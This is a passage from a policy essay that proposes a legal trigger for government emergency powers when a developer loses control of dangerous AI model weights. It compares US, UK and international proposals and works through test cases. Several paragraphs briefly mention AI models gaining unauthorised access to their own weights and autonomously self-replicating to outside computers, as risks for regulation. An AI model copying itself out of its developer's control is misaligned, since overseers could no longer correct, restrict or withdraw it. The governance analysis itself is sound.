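A rule with only the capability element would be a capability trigger. Barnett recommends something close to this. He thinks creating a catastrophically dangerous model should be enough to trigger monitoring of how the developer runs its models and surveillance to ensure the weights do not leave. That could make sense as permanent regulation, but an emergency declared on those terms might last as long as the model existed.

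"Control" needs a definition too. UK AISI says the developer of a closed model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards, decide who has access and withdraw the model. A developer has lost control of a copy when it can do none of these things for that copy. This test covers theft, leaks, open release and self-copying without naming them. It excludes a copy on a cloud company's servers that the developer can still switch off.

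The rule should require credible evidence but not certainty, since a government may never prove what a thief took. It should also cover cases where the developer will lose control of the weights by a known date. Otherwise it would apply only after the best chance to act had passed.

#### No equivalent that anyone can download

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that dangerous biological work requires. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss. If someone had stolen gpt-oss a week before its release, the public danger would hardly have changed. A rule that didn't require a meaningful increase in danger might still have triggered an emergency.

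The comparison should cover the dangerous capability rather than overall ability. The rule also needs a margin, or a trivially better model would count as having no equivalent. UK AISI and CAISI rate hacking skill on a scale where a model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 200-point margin would require about three times the odds. The margin has to be larger than the measurement error, which was unusually large for K3 because its rating came from a single test.

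#### A measure that could still reduce the harm

Some releases may have no remedy, and declaring an emergency over one would give a government powers without protecting anybody. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that incident databases and lists of AI risks sort failures by cause and harm, not by remedy. It argues that governments can work out what response capability they need across many possible futures, but that comparing the risks accurately is not feasible. If so, officials could list most of the useful measures in advance.

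This element's weakness is that a government can nearly always think of something to do. The declaration should therefore name the measure, who will carry it out and why ordinary powers would be too slow. Shutting down the developer's own service after a theft would usually fail this test, because the thief's copy would keep running.

#### An end date

The government may never recover the weights, so the emergency needs a fixed time limit. Ninety days is long enough for urgent repairs. The government could renew the emergency only if the named measure was unfinished and every other condition still held.

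Put together, the wording would be:

> The government may use emergency powers for up to 90 days if there is credible evidence that:
>
> 1. a model has a dangerous capability when tested without its safeguards;
> 2. the developer has lost control of a copy of the weights, or will lose it by a known date;
> 3. no openly available model comes close to it in that capability; and
> 4. at least one named emergency measure could still substantially reduce the harm.

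### How published proposals differ

Under several proposals, the trigger would come later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would allow emergency orders only once a covered incident "has occurred". A model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights could count, but the bill does not list theft of the weights by a person or their publication by a developer. The bill applies by default to companies that offer a model as a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a company that only published weights would be exempt.

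The bill excludes structured testing, which would apparently leave out a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The wording above has no such exclusion. It depends on where a copy ends up, not on what the model was doing when it left.

Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in 2025 that the UK government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let a minister shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic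 risk. The theft of weights alone would not meet this test, but a theft in which AI did the hacking might. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early June, but ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that a member of the House of Lords has proposed similar powers.

Neither the American nor the British text sets an end date for an order. The British minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, which would expose the order to criticism but not end it.

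Other proposals would apply earlier. Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary 2025 framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI with two thresholds. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on its further development or public release. One red line concerns making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The framework can therefore restrict a model whose weights have never left the developer.

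International lists of red lines mostly concern how AI systems behave and what people do with them. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling weapons of mass destruction as examples. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international meetings on AI safety, lists autonomous replication or improvement first. The red lines on replication would cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside computer, but not a spy who copied them.

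Two texts come closer to treating spread as a danger in itself. A global call for red lines suggests prohibiting the uncontrolled release of AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and disrupt critical infrastructure, according to *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*. That ban might not cover a general model used mostly for ordinary programming. A June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) lists both theft by a "covered nation" and a model's vulnerability to having its weights copied as national-security risks. "Covered nation" covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so theft by a criminal group would have to count under the more general item about copying.

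Broader wording would catch more cases. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* proposes a definition that covers extraordinary events that arise from AI's development, use or malfunction and could seriously harm more than one country. It doesn't require that anyone has been hurt, but it is unclear whether a theft counts as development, use or malfunction. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) includes emergency powers. In an earlier version, these addressed "imminent AI threats", according to thezvi's *RTFB*. Such a phrase could cover a planned theft, but also almost anything else that worried an official.

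### Five test cases

The last three cases are invented. The end date limits an emergency once it has begun, so it does not affect whether the trigger fires.

| Case | Dangerous capability | Control lost, or soon to be | No open equivalent | Useful measure | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | No | Yes | Does not arise | Does not arise | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Borderline | Yes, by 27 July | No, its lead was too small | Yes | No |
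| Invented: one state steals an unreleased model a year ahead of open ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented: someone posts the same model publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for hacking, perhaps not for biology | Yes for hacking; for biology, only if a measure would help |
| Invented: an old model leaks after better ones are open | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |

The result for K3 depends on the margin. K3 scored 32% on the exploit test, against 24% for the best earlier open model. If these are treated as success rates, K3 had about one and a half times the odds of success, well short of a threefold margin. Four closed models already on the market had completed the same simulated network attack as K3, but they do not count as open equivalents because their developers can still cut users off. Without a margin, the decision would depend on whether the ability to attack small, weakly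 defended networks is dangerous enough. The table judges K3 on hacking alone.

In the state theft case, the trigger can fire only if somebody discovers the theft. If that takes 14 months, an open model may have caught up with the stolen one by then, and the government would have to rely on ordinary law.

The public posting exposes two faults in the wording. Read literally, the third condition fails as soon as the weights are online, because an identical model is then openly available. The rule should therefore ignore copies of the model and versions made from it. The second fault is that if the state that stole the model later posts it, the posting might not count as a new event, because the developer had already lost control, even though the model is now available to everyone. The rule should treat a large increase in the number of holders as a fresh loss of control, so that the government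 could declare a second emergency with measures suited to a public release.

The result would be different if the old model could do something dangerous that the newer open models could not. Suppose the newer models' developers had filtered out knowledge of dangerous biology and the old model's developer had not. The old model would then have no open equivalent in biology, so its leak could fire the trigger even if it was poor at everything else.

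### Acting before the weights are gone

An announced release fits the wording well because it comes with a date. The government usually doesn't know when a planned theft will happen, so it can't tell how long its precautions must last. In the earlier example, a lockdown did 12 units of harm and a theft would do 100, so a warning about a model known to be dangerous had to be more than 12% likely to be right to justify the lockdown. If the lockdown instead does 12 units of harm every month and must last *n* months to outlast the attempt, the warning must be more than 12*n*% likely to be right. That is 36% for three months. A nine-month lockdown would do more harm than the theft, so even a certain warning wouldn't justify it.

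The trigger could allow evidence of a specific attempt in place of a date, with that kind of emergency limited to 30 days and renewable only on new evidence. A thief could wait for the order to expire, so the developer would have to use the 30 days to make the theft harder, for example by removing the recruited employee's access and closing the route the weights would take out.

A legislature could also limit the order at this stage to steps that secure the weights, such as isolating a data centre. A false warning would then do limited damage, but the government would need other legal authority for the pre-emptive disruption of the attacker's operations that Wasil and colleagues suggest.

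For an announced release, the 90 days should run from the declaration, so that the emergency does not grow longer if the developer repeatedly postpones the release.

### An emergency that never ends

Each emergency has an end date, but a new release could start another before the last one expires. Suppose qualifying releases happen at random, *r* times a year on average, and each starts a new 90-day period. A country is then under emergency powers whenever there has been a qualifying release in the past 90 days, or about a quarter of a year. On average, the share of time spent under emergency powers is about 1 − e^(−*r*/4).

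| Qualifying releases a year | Share of time under emergency powers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 12 | 95% |

Kimi K3 came out in late July 2026, GLM-5.3 in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. If all three had qualified, the emergency would have continued almost without a break until February 2027.

A larger margin would reduce the number of qualifying releases, but it would also miss larger advances in capability. The wording could also allow only one emergency for each level of a dangerous capability. A later model at the same level could not start another unless it required a measure that the government was not already using. After one renewal, the government would have to ask the legislature for an ordinary law. The legislature might do nothing, and the powers would then lapse while hospitals and power stations still had flaws to repair.

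Ordinary law could also deal with most releases before they become emergencies. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer openly releases a model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks. They note that one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Their system would delay some useful models and would not bind developers abroad. But governments could then keep emergency powers for thefts, leaks and foreign releases, which a domestic rule can't prevent.

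### A baseline that keeps rising

Conversely, open models could become very dangerous without ever meeting the trigger's conditions. This example starts from GLM-5.2's real score of 24% on the exploit test. The later scores are hypothetical and assume that each release doubles the odds of success.

| Open model | Success rate | Odds compared with the previous model | Odds compared with the start |
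|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24% | | |
| Release 1 | 39% | 2 times | 2 times |
| Release 2 | 56% | 2 times | 4 times |
| Release 3 | 72% | 2 times | 8 times |
| Release 4 | 83% | 2 times | 16 times |

The last model has 16 times the odds of the first, but no release has three times the odds of the one before it, so none meets the third condition. Steps between real models can be larger. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro had more than eight times the odds of K3, which came out about three months earlier, though GLM-5.3 came out between them.

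A government could compare each new model with the best open model of a year earlier. If the releases in the table came three months apart, the trigger would fire at Release 2. But by this measure, that model would be only twice as good as one people could already download, so blocking it would achieve little. The older baseline makes more sense for defensive measures such as software repair, which respond to everything that has spread over the year. To delay or block a release, the government should still have to show that the model is clearly better than the best open model today.

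This makes a permanent emergency more likely, because Releases 3 and 4 would also qualify. The limit of one emergency per level of capability would have to apply here too, with levels far enough apart that an ordinary improvement did not count as a new level.

Alternatively, an open model could count as an equivalent, and so raise the baseline, only once society could protect itself against it. This option comes closest to what matters, but it is hard to estimate how long defences will take, and for some biological dangers they might never be ready. In that case the baseline would not rise, and every later model with the same ability would qualify.

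A fixed limit, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, avoids comparing a model with others. It works well for the first open model to cross it. After that, blocking more models with the same ability adds little, and the government needs a different reason to act.

These baselines don't help when a capability spreads without any weights leaving a developer. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which lets more groups train a model of that ability themselves. A model that a state built in private and kept secure would never meet the second condition, however dangerous it was.
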